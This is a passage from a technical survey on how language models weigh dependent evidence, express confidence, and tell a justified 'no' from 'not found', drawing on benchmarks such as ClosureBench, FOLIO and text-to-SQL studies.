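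The way a program divides text into records also affects how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four models the same 160 words from one document either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text increased the weight the models gave to its side of a question by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record reduced its weight by 9 to 32 points.

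Repetition doesn't always have such effects. In a small test reported in *CUE-R* (2026), duplicating a passage changed whether the answer was correct for at most 7% of 60 questions. That test only repeated a passage, whereas Schuster and colleagues set the repeated statement against a contrary one. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also finds that larger models' answers tend to be more stable.

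The best current models can weigh dependent reports almost perfectly when told about the dependence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses made-up puzzles in which two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt states how closely reports from the same source are related, so the exact answer can be calculated. The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, where 1 is the weight of a single independent report.

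| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at the two middle levels. Haiku, a smaller model, gave three copies of one report nearly the weight of three separate reports. An instruction to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it made Opus and Sol worse when the reports were independent, because they followed it and ignored good evidence.

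Real web pages aren't labelled with how correlated they are. Liu and colleagues point out that no program can always work out from the text alone which records share an origin, because independent reporting and copying can produce identical text. A search system therefore needs to keep links, bylines and other records of where a page got its information.

A model may recognize that two reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly identified the source of a second report on a kidney trial in all ten attempts. But when it was asked in five separate prompts to weigh the evidence, it counted that report as independent support every time. It stopped doing so when told how the reports were related or how to treat related studies in general. A Qwen model made the same mistake with or without this help.

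Ignoring the origins of reports can make a program's estimates much less reliable. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) compares two ways of combining 16 reports that all derive from one source. The program's ranges contained the true value 40% of the time when it treated the reports as independent, and 86% of the time when it took their common origin into account.

### Asking whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted

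Belnap's four values suggest asking a model two questions about a claim instead of one. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built this way. One prompt asks the model to verify the claim and end with "verified" or "cannot verify", and another asks it to refute the claim and end with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The system repeats each prompt, takes the majority reply, and treats a claim as settled only if exactly one of the two attempts succeeds.

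| Verified? | Refuted? | Result | Share of SimpleQA claims, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 23% |
| No | Yes | False | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | Conflict, so abstain | 31% |
| No | No | Ignorance, so abstain | 11% |

Allen and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 800 claims, half of them true, from two sets of factual questions. They scored the answers by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives true and false claims equal weight. On SimpleQA, the larger models scored 0.74 when asked the two questions and 0.66 when asked only to say "true" or "false". The improvement averaged about six points over all the tests. But the models abstained on nearly half the claims, and the method took about twice as much time and text.

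The comparison doesn't show that two judgments beat one probability, because the models in the simpler test had to judge every claim. Almost any useful confidence score would improve their results if they could skip the hardest 40% or so. A fairer test would ask for a single probability, drop the same number of claims, starting with the least certain, and compare results on the rest. Allen and colleagues object that models' confidence scores are badly calibrated, but this test would only need the scores to rank the claims well.

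The method is also meant to separate conflict from ignorance, but the results there are less encouraging. On SimpleQA, the GPT models found both a verification and a refutation for 59% of claims and almost never found neither. The Claude models found both for 20% of claims and neither for 30%. Since the claims were the same, the difference must partly reflect how each family of models responds to the prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that "both" means the evidence in the world conflicts.

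The four values are more useful when the two judgments come from different sources. Allen and colleagues also built a knowledge base about medicines, with 228 stored statements and 712 that its rules derived. Some of the derived statements were dangerous, such as the claim that opioids are not addictive. The language model could refute them, so the system marked them as conflicts, 92 in all. The system's logic kept these contradictions from spreading, and a person could look for the faulty rule.

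### Belief masses and probability intervals

Subjective logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) applies it to the arguments with which engineers justify confidence in a system. In the usual version, r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it give

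belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W),

where W is a constant, often 2. The table applies this to the claim that flight 205 is late.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One report each way | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten reports each way | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| One report of a delay | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
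| Ten copies of that report, counted separately | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |

The first three rows separate a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, but the last row counts copies as new evidence, the same mistake as in a certainty factor of 0.92. An extra number for uncertainty doesn't correct this mistake, because the copies lower that number too.

Researchers have begun to use related methods with neural models. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) applies Dempster-Shafer theory to models that describe images, and treats conflicting evidence as a sign that the description is wrong. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the theory to look for a wider range of faults. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) uses belief functions in language models, and *Credal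 Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses sets of probability distributions.

None of these has yet been shown to be better than a single calibrated probability. If a system's threshold for answering is 0.5 and its interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, it needs another rule to decide whether to answer. As Cheeseman argued, the extra information is useful mainly when there is time to look for more evidence.

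### Words and numbers for the reader

A confidence estimate must also be expressed in a form the user will understand. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarizes more than 50 years of research in which people assigned very different probabilities to the same words. Only five expressions had meanings consistent enough for a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), readers also take a phrase to mean a higher probability if the event is common or its consequences are severe.

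Strong wording also makes people more willing to rely on an answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and the start of a reply, such as "It is most likely". They then chose between using the answer and looking it up later. In every language tested, they relied more on strong expressions than on weak or moderate ones. A model that says "certainly" too often will therefore lead people to skip checks they should make.

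Numbers are less ambiguous than words, and models can learn to use either. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a model trained to give numbers matched its underlying confidence about as well as models trained to use words. But numbers can suggest more precision than they have. In the life-expectancy test, Michael and colleagues found that ordinary chat models gave round numbers 91% of the time, so a stated 80% may be little more exact than "likely".

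A reply such as "likely, about 70%" expresses the model's confidence in both a word and a number but omits the evidence. If the model adds that five websites report the flight delay and all cite the same passenger, the reader can see why checking a sixth website wouldn't help but calling the airline might.

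## Telling "no" from "not found" in a language model's answers

If a traveller asks whether there is a flight from Halifax to Vancouver and a search finds none, there may be no such flight, or the search may have missed it. Prolog concludes "no" when every attempt at a proof has failed. A language model that fails to recall a flight hasn't done an exhaustive search like this.

### Why failing to recall isn't a failed search

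Negation as failure gives a correct "no" if the program searches a known store, the search covers all of it, and the store contains every fact of the relevant kind. A model working from memory can't meet any of these conditions. Its weights hold no list of flights to search. It always has a most probable next word, so it never reaches a point where a search has clearly failed. One wording of a question may bring out a fact that another doesn't, so asking again doesn't make the search complete. The training text may also have left the flight out.

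A model's failure to recall a claim is still evidence that the claim is false, but only to the extent that the model would probably have recalled it if it were true. For an individual flight, nobody knows how likely the model would be to recall it.

Researchers who test models on invented concepts have a similar problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats a concept as non-existent if it doesn't appear in a large collection of web text, but notes that some of these concepts may be real, or may date from after 2023, when the collection ends. It also notes that chatbots with web search often declined such questions, probably because the search found no matches. In that situation a chatbot can accurately say that it found nothing, but saying that the concept doesn't exist would go beyond the evidence.

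Tools can meet the conditions better than a model's memory can. A database query checks every relevant row and then ends, so an empty result means that no row matched. A logic solver can also complete a search and report that it found nothing. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets a language model run Prolog. If a search reaches its depth limit before it finishes, the tool reports this separately from a failed search, so the model has no reason to confuse the two.

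Document search is less suitable, because it usually ranks passages by relevance and returns the best few even when none is useful. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect its own failure. Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, are also bad at stopping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), seven agents used search tools that had stopped working. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant but kept searching until its budget ran out. Like a timeout in Prolog, a search that ends because the budget ran out doesn't justify a "no".

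### One question and three timetables

Suppose an assistant has access to the four-row timetable and a user asks, "Is there a direct flight from Halifax to Vancouver today?" A careful assistant would proceed like this:

1. It turns the question into a query for rows with Halifax under "From" and Vancouver under "To".
2. It runs the query and confirms that it finished without an error.
3. If a row matches, the answer is "yes".
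4. If no row matches, the assistant looks for a statement of what the timetable covers in full. It answers "no" only if that coverage includes every flight from Halifax to Vancouver today.

| What the assistant has | Completeness statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A complete timetable | "This table lists every direct flight between Canadian cities today." | "No, there is no direct flight today." |
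| A partial timetable | "This table lists every direct flight out of Toronto today. Flights from other cities may be missing." | "I don't know. The timetable shows none, but it may not include every flight from Halifax." |
| No timetable | None | "I don't know. I have no timetable to check." |

The rows are the same in the first two cases, and only the completeness statement changes the answer. With the partial timetable, the assistant could still say "no" to a question about direct flights from Toronto to Victoria. With no timetable, it might recall from its training text that an airline once flew from Halifax to Vancouver. It can mention this, but it can't tell from this whether there is a flight today, because schedules change.

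A source can be complete and still not cover the question. A full list of one airline's flights doesn't rule out a flight by another. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) state the condition formally in *When Absence Is Evidence*. If S(q) is everything the question asks about and S(E) is everything the evidence covers in full, then a search that finds nothing justifies "no" only when S(q) ⊆ S(E).

### Tests that state the assumption

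Early tests of logical reasoning each used one assumption throughout. For *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) made two versions of a large set of puzzles about facts and rules such as "Charlie is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are kind". One version is closed-world, and the other is open-world and allows "unknown" as a third answer. A model with 11 billion weights got 99.6% of the closed-world answers and 99.7% of the open-world answers right. But it had learned each assumption from tens of thousands of similar puzzles, so the results don't show that it could switch assumptions on request.

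*FOLIO* (2022) introduced more natural stories, each with a conclusion that the story makes true, false or leaves unknown. GPT-4 chose the right label about 64% of the time, and models tended to answer "true" too often. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o made a closed-world mistake, answering "false" in 419 of the 1,617 trials where the right answer was "uncertain". *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) found the same confusion and added a warning to the prompt that failing to prove a conclusion doesn't make it false.

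More recent models often make the opposite mistake. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), three leading models declined to choose "true" or "false" on 15% to 22% of FOLIO questions that had a definite answer. The prompt can make this much worse. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "unknown" 75.5% of the time under a strict format that left no room for step-by-step reasoning. On another test, *JustLogic* (2025), GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of the uncertain items but 83% of the false ones, though a flaw in the test makes uncertain items easier to spot.

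Some of FOLIO's own labels are also wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked one part of it by hand and found errors in about 8% of the labels, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

A better test keeps the facts fixed and changes only the assumption. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) wrote 320 short scenarios for *ClosureBench* and gave each one to the models three times, under an open-world assumption, a closed-world assumption and local closure. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The service has passed the tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. The claim that it may go live is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world one. Under local closure, the answer depends on whether the prompt lists permission to go live among the complete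 relations.

In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer changes with the assumption. The table shows how often models answered all three versions of these scenarios correctly, and how often they answered "false" when local closure required it. The last column comes from a variant in which the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information.

| Model | Overall accuracy | All three versions right | "False" when local closure requires it | Asked for information when it should have denied |
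|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 45.6% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here. A program that ignored the stated assumption and always treated missing facts as false would score 70%, but it would not get all three versions right for any of the 192 scenarios. Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium always answered "unknown" when local closure left a relation open, so their mistakes under local closure came from answering "unknown" too often. Some models also made mistakes when the assumption changed during a conversation. When a new message shortened the list of complete relations but kept the relevant one,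 Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" 97% of the time.

The scenarios came from templates, and the test didn't include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a harder task. It used rules that depend on each other's failure, like the dispatcher's two rules about gates, and specified which reading of "not" to use, such as the well-founded semantics. Two leading models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered every question correctly under all four readings. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, and changed their answers in more than half of cases when Bao and colleagues changed only the order of the rules.

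### When the model has to judge completeness

People rarely tell an assistant which parts of a source are complete, so it has to infer this from descriptions such as "official index" or "top 20 search results". Min and colleagues tested this with 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same question and the same facts, and the facts don't mention the thing the user asks about. Only one example's source covers the question completely, so the right answer is "no" for that example and "unknown" for the other.

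| Model | Wrong "no", plain prompt | Wrong "unknown", plain prompt | Wrong "no", with the rule and reasoning | Wrong "unknown", with the rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 28% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 25% | 5% |

The prompt for the last two columns explained when absence justifies a "no" and told the model to reason step by step. This helped all three models, but they still had trouble when the type of source was the only clue to its coverage. Under the four main prompts, the models correctly answered "no" for at least 82% of the complete sources of this kind, but correctly answered "unknown" for at most 28% of the partial ones.

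Min and colleagues found similar errors with real lists of conference papers. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku always correctly answered "no" when it had the full lists from both collections in the question. It also recognized 98% of the time that a full list from only one collection wasn't enough. When the list was a selection of titles from both, it correctly answered "unknown" only 28% of the time.

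These models answered "no" too often when nobody had stated what was complete, while most of the models in ClosureBench answered "no" too rarely when given such a statement. The two tests used different models, so they don't establish a general pattern. But they suggest that a developer who has a completeness statement should let ordinary software apply it in step 4 above, instead of putting it in the prompt and relying on the model.

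### Retrieved passages that don't contain the answer

Many assistants search a document collection and paste the best passages into the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the passages sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to establish Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

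Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort questions this way, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It judged the passages insufficient for 55% of the questions in one standard test. On such questions, models from 2024 gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. But the best models still answered 35% to 62% of them correctly, sometimes because the passages filled a gap in what the model already knew. Declining every question with insufficient passages would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore used both sufficiency and the model's confidence to decide when the model should answer. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share it got right by 2% to 10%.

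*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain on small models, giving them five passages for each question. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, the researchers replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This is unsurprising, since an altered passage can count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. A model given the false statement "flight 102 leaves from gate C9" can detect the error only if it has the correct gate from training or another source.

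Models can also abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen3 reasoning model declined to answer 12% of the questions that its passages answered, and smaller models tended to do worse. Other questions need a mixed reply. If a user asks when flight 101 leaves and from which gate, and the timetable lists only the time, the model should answer "08:10" to the first part and "I don't know" to the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* scores each part separately, because one score for the whole reply can't show whether the model abstained on the right part.

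### Letting a solver do the reasoning

A model can also translate a question into a formal language and leave the reasoning to a solver. In Mensfelt and colleagues' system, the model writes a Prolog program and a query, Prolog runs them, and any error message goes back to the model for another attempt. On 400 reasoning puzzles, GPT-4.1 answered 76% correctly by itself and 100% with Prolog.

The benefit was clearest on 200 puzzles with an unusual rule for negation. In these puzzles, a condition such as "not dull" holds if the story doesn't state that the person is dull, even if another rule implies that they are. In a similar puzzle, o4-mini worked out from the rules that Charlie was dull and gave the wrong answer, although the prompt had explained the negation rule. On the 200 puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and o4-mini scored 94% when they reasoned in words. With Prolog, Claude Sonnet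 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 99%.

The solver removes mistakes in applying the rules, but a wrong translation still gives a wrong answer. Translation was fairly easy in Mensfelt and colleagues' test, because the puzzles used simple sentences and the prompt told the model how to write the unusual negation in Prolog. Bao and colleagues also tried a solver on 44 puzzles about undefined statements. It raised the three open models' scores from 49–62% to 74–95%, but one model produced a usable program for only 38 of the 44 puzzles.

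Natural text is harder to translate. Brunello and colleagues checked FOLIO formulas that people had written or reviewed and found errors in 42.5% of them. They corrected the errors and then tested three models, which translated 59% to 74% of the items correctly when given the right vocabulary in their prompts. Most of the errors in the original formulas were valid logic with the wrong meaning. A solver accepts such a formula and returns a definite answer to a different question, with a proof that can make the answer look more reliable than it is.

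A solver can also return "unknown" because the translation omits something readers take for granted. For example, a program given the fact that flight 102 left Toronto at 09:00 can't derive that the plane was no longer at the gate at 10:00 unless someone adds a rule about departures. About 2% of the FOLIO items depended on such unstated knowledge.

### Empty results and nulls in SQL

With databases, the language is usually SQL, and a small mistake in translation can produce a false "no". *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) describes a model that searched for "clip" when the database contained "Clip". The query ran normally but found nothing. Similarly, an assistant that searched the timetable for "St Johns" would miss the flight to St. John's, and a completeness statement would make its wrong "no" look justified.

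An empty result can mean that the query is faulty or that no such flight exists. Faulty queries return nothing often enough that *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) uses empty results as a warning sign. But a system that rewrites its query until it finds something will never give a correct "no". It is better to check whether the values in the query appear in the table. Halifax and Vancouver both do, so a spelling mistake is unlikely, but "St Johns" doesn't, so it may be misspelled.

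Nulls also cause sorting errors. Some databases put nulls first when they sort from lowest to highest, so a query that takes the top row to find the cheapest flight may return one whose price is missing. In the same study, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o removed about 43% of errors overall but didn't reduce errors in sorting columns with nulls.

Nulls can also cause errors in counting. *ETM* (2024) notes that `COUNT(*)` and a count of a single column agree only if the column has no nulls. For the timetable, `COUNT(*)` gives four flights but `COUNT(gate)` gives three. Nulls can also make `NOT IN` and `NOT EXISTS` disagree, and *Time to Move on* (2026) shows that `EXCEPT`, another way to ask for the rows of one table that aren't in a second, can give another result again. A language model that swaps one of these three for another as if they were equivalent can therefore change the answer.

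According to *MCI-SQL* (2026), when a query returns only a null, models tend to exclude it by adding the condition `IS NOT NULL`, which usually departs from what the user asked. If someone asks for flight 101's gate, a row with a null gate at least shows that the flight exists, but the added condition removes that row and leaves an empty result. *MCI-SQL* therefore gives the model different instructions for null results, empty results and failed queries.

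*Never the Number* (2026) proposes a stricter remedy. Its system answers only from a fixed set of questions, each with an approved SQL query, and users confirm which question they mean. This prevents the system from inventing a faulty query but leaves it unable to answer any question outside the set. The paper argues that a system with 85% accuracy is unusable without supervision because users can't tell which answers are wrong. Such accuracy figures are also uncertain, since *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found many errors in the reference answers of two standard tests.

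### Giving a reason for "I don't know"

A reply is more useful if it explains why there is no answer. The timetable can illustrate the main reasons and how to check for each one.

| Reason | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| No such thing | There is no flight from Halifax to Vancouver | An empty result and a statement that the timetable is complete |
| Not recorded | Flight 101 has a gate, but a clerk didn't enter it | A null marked "unknown" |
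| Not yet known | The airport hasn't assigned flight 101 a gate | A null marked "not yet assigned" |
| Ambiguous question | "When does the Vancouver flight leave?" could mean the flight to Vancouver or the one from it | Two reasonable queries with different answers |
| False premise | "Why is flight 999 late?" | No flight 999 in a complete timetable |
| Outside the vocabulary | The ferry to Victoria | No table or column for ferries |
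| Failed tool | The database doesn't respond | An error message |

Because SQL has only one null, a model connected to an ordinary database usually can't tell "not recorded" from "not yet known".

Researchers have built parts of this scheme. *PRACTIQ* (2024) created database questions with labelled faults, such as a value that doesn't occur in the data or tables that can't be joined. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers agents that lack a suitable tool, have a tool that keeps failing, or get contradictory results. When sources disagree, the agent must tell the user, and choosing one source without comment counts as a failure.

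Many abstention tests don't check why a model abstained, so a high score doesn't show that the model can explain its reason. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) include the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A model passes if it points out the mistaken assumption, but also if it merely apologizes and declines to help. The benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues has the same limitation.

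The tests that do check reasons suggest that models are less reliable at giving reasons than at answering. In one part of ClosureBench, models had to name the source that settled the question and state whether a fact's absence from it meant "no". Mistral Medium got the answer right 92% of the time, but the answer and both reasons right only 79% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence as a "no" in 30% of the cases where the source was incomplete. Min and colleagues asked models to describe what the question covered and what the evidence covered before deciding. In 45% to 72% of the wrong replies, depending on the model, the first mistake was in the description of the evidence.

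Software can read some reasons from an error message, a typed null or a completeness statement, so those reasons don't depend on the model's judgment. Ambiguity is harder to identify. *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (2025) defines an incomplete question as one to which an all-knowing oracle gives no answer, and an ambiguous question as one to which it gives several. No real system has such an oracle, so the study labels questions "possibly incomplete" or "possibly ambiguous" instead. Even the two reviewers who checked FOLIO for Brunello and colleagues, both trained in logic, initially disagreed in about one case in ten about whether a sentence was ambiguous.
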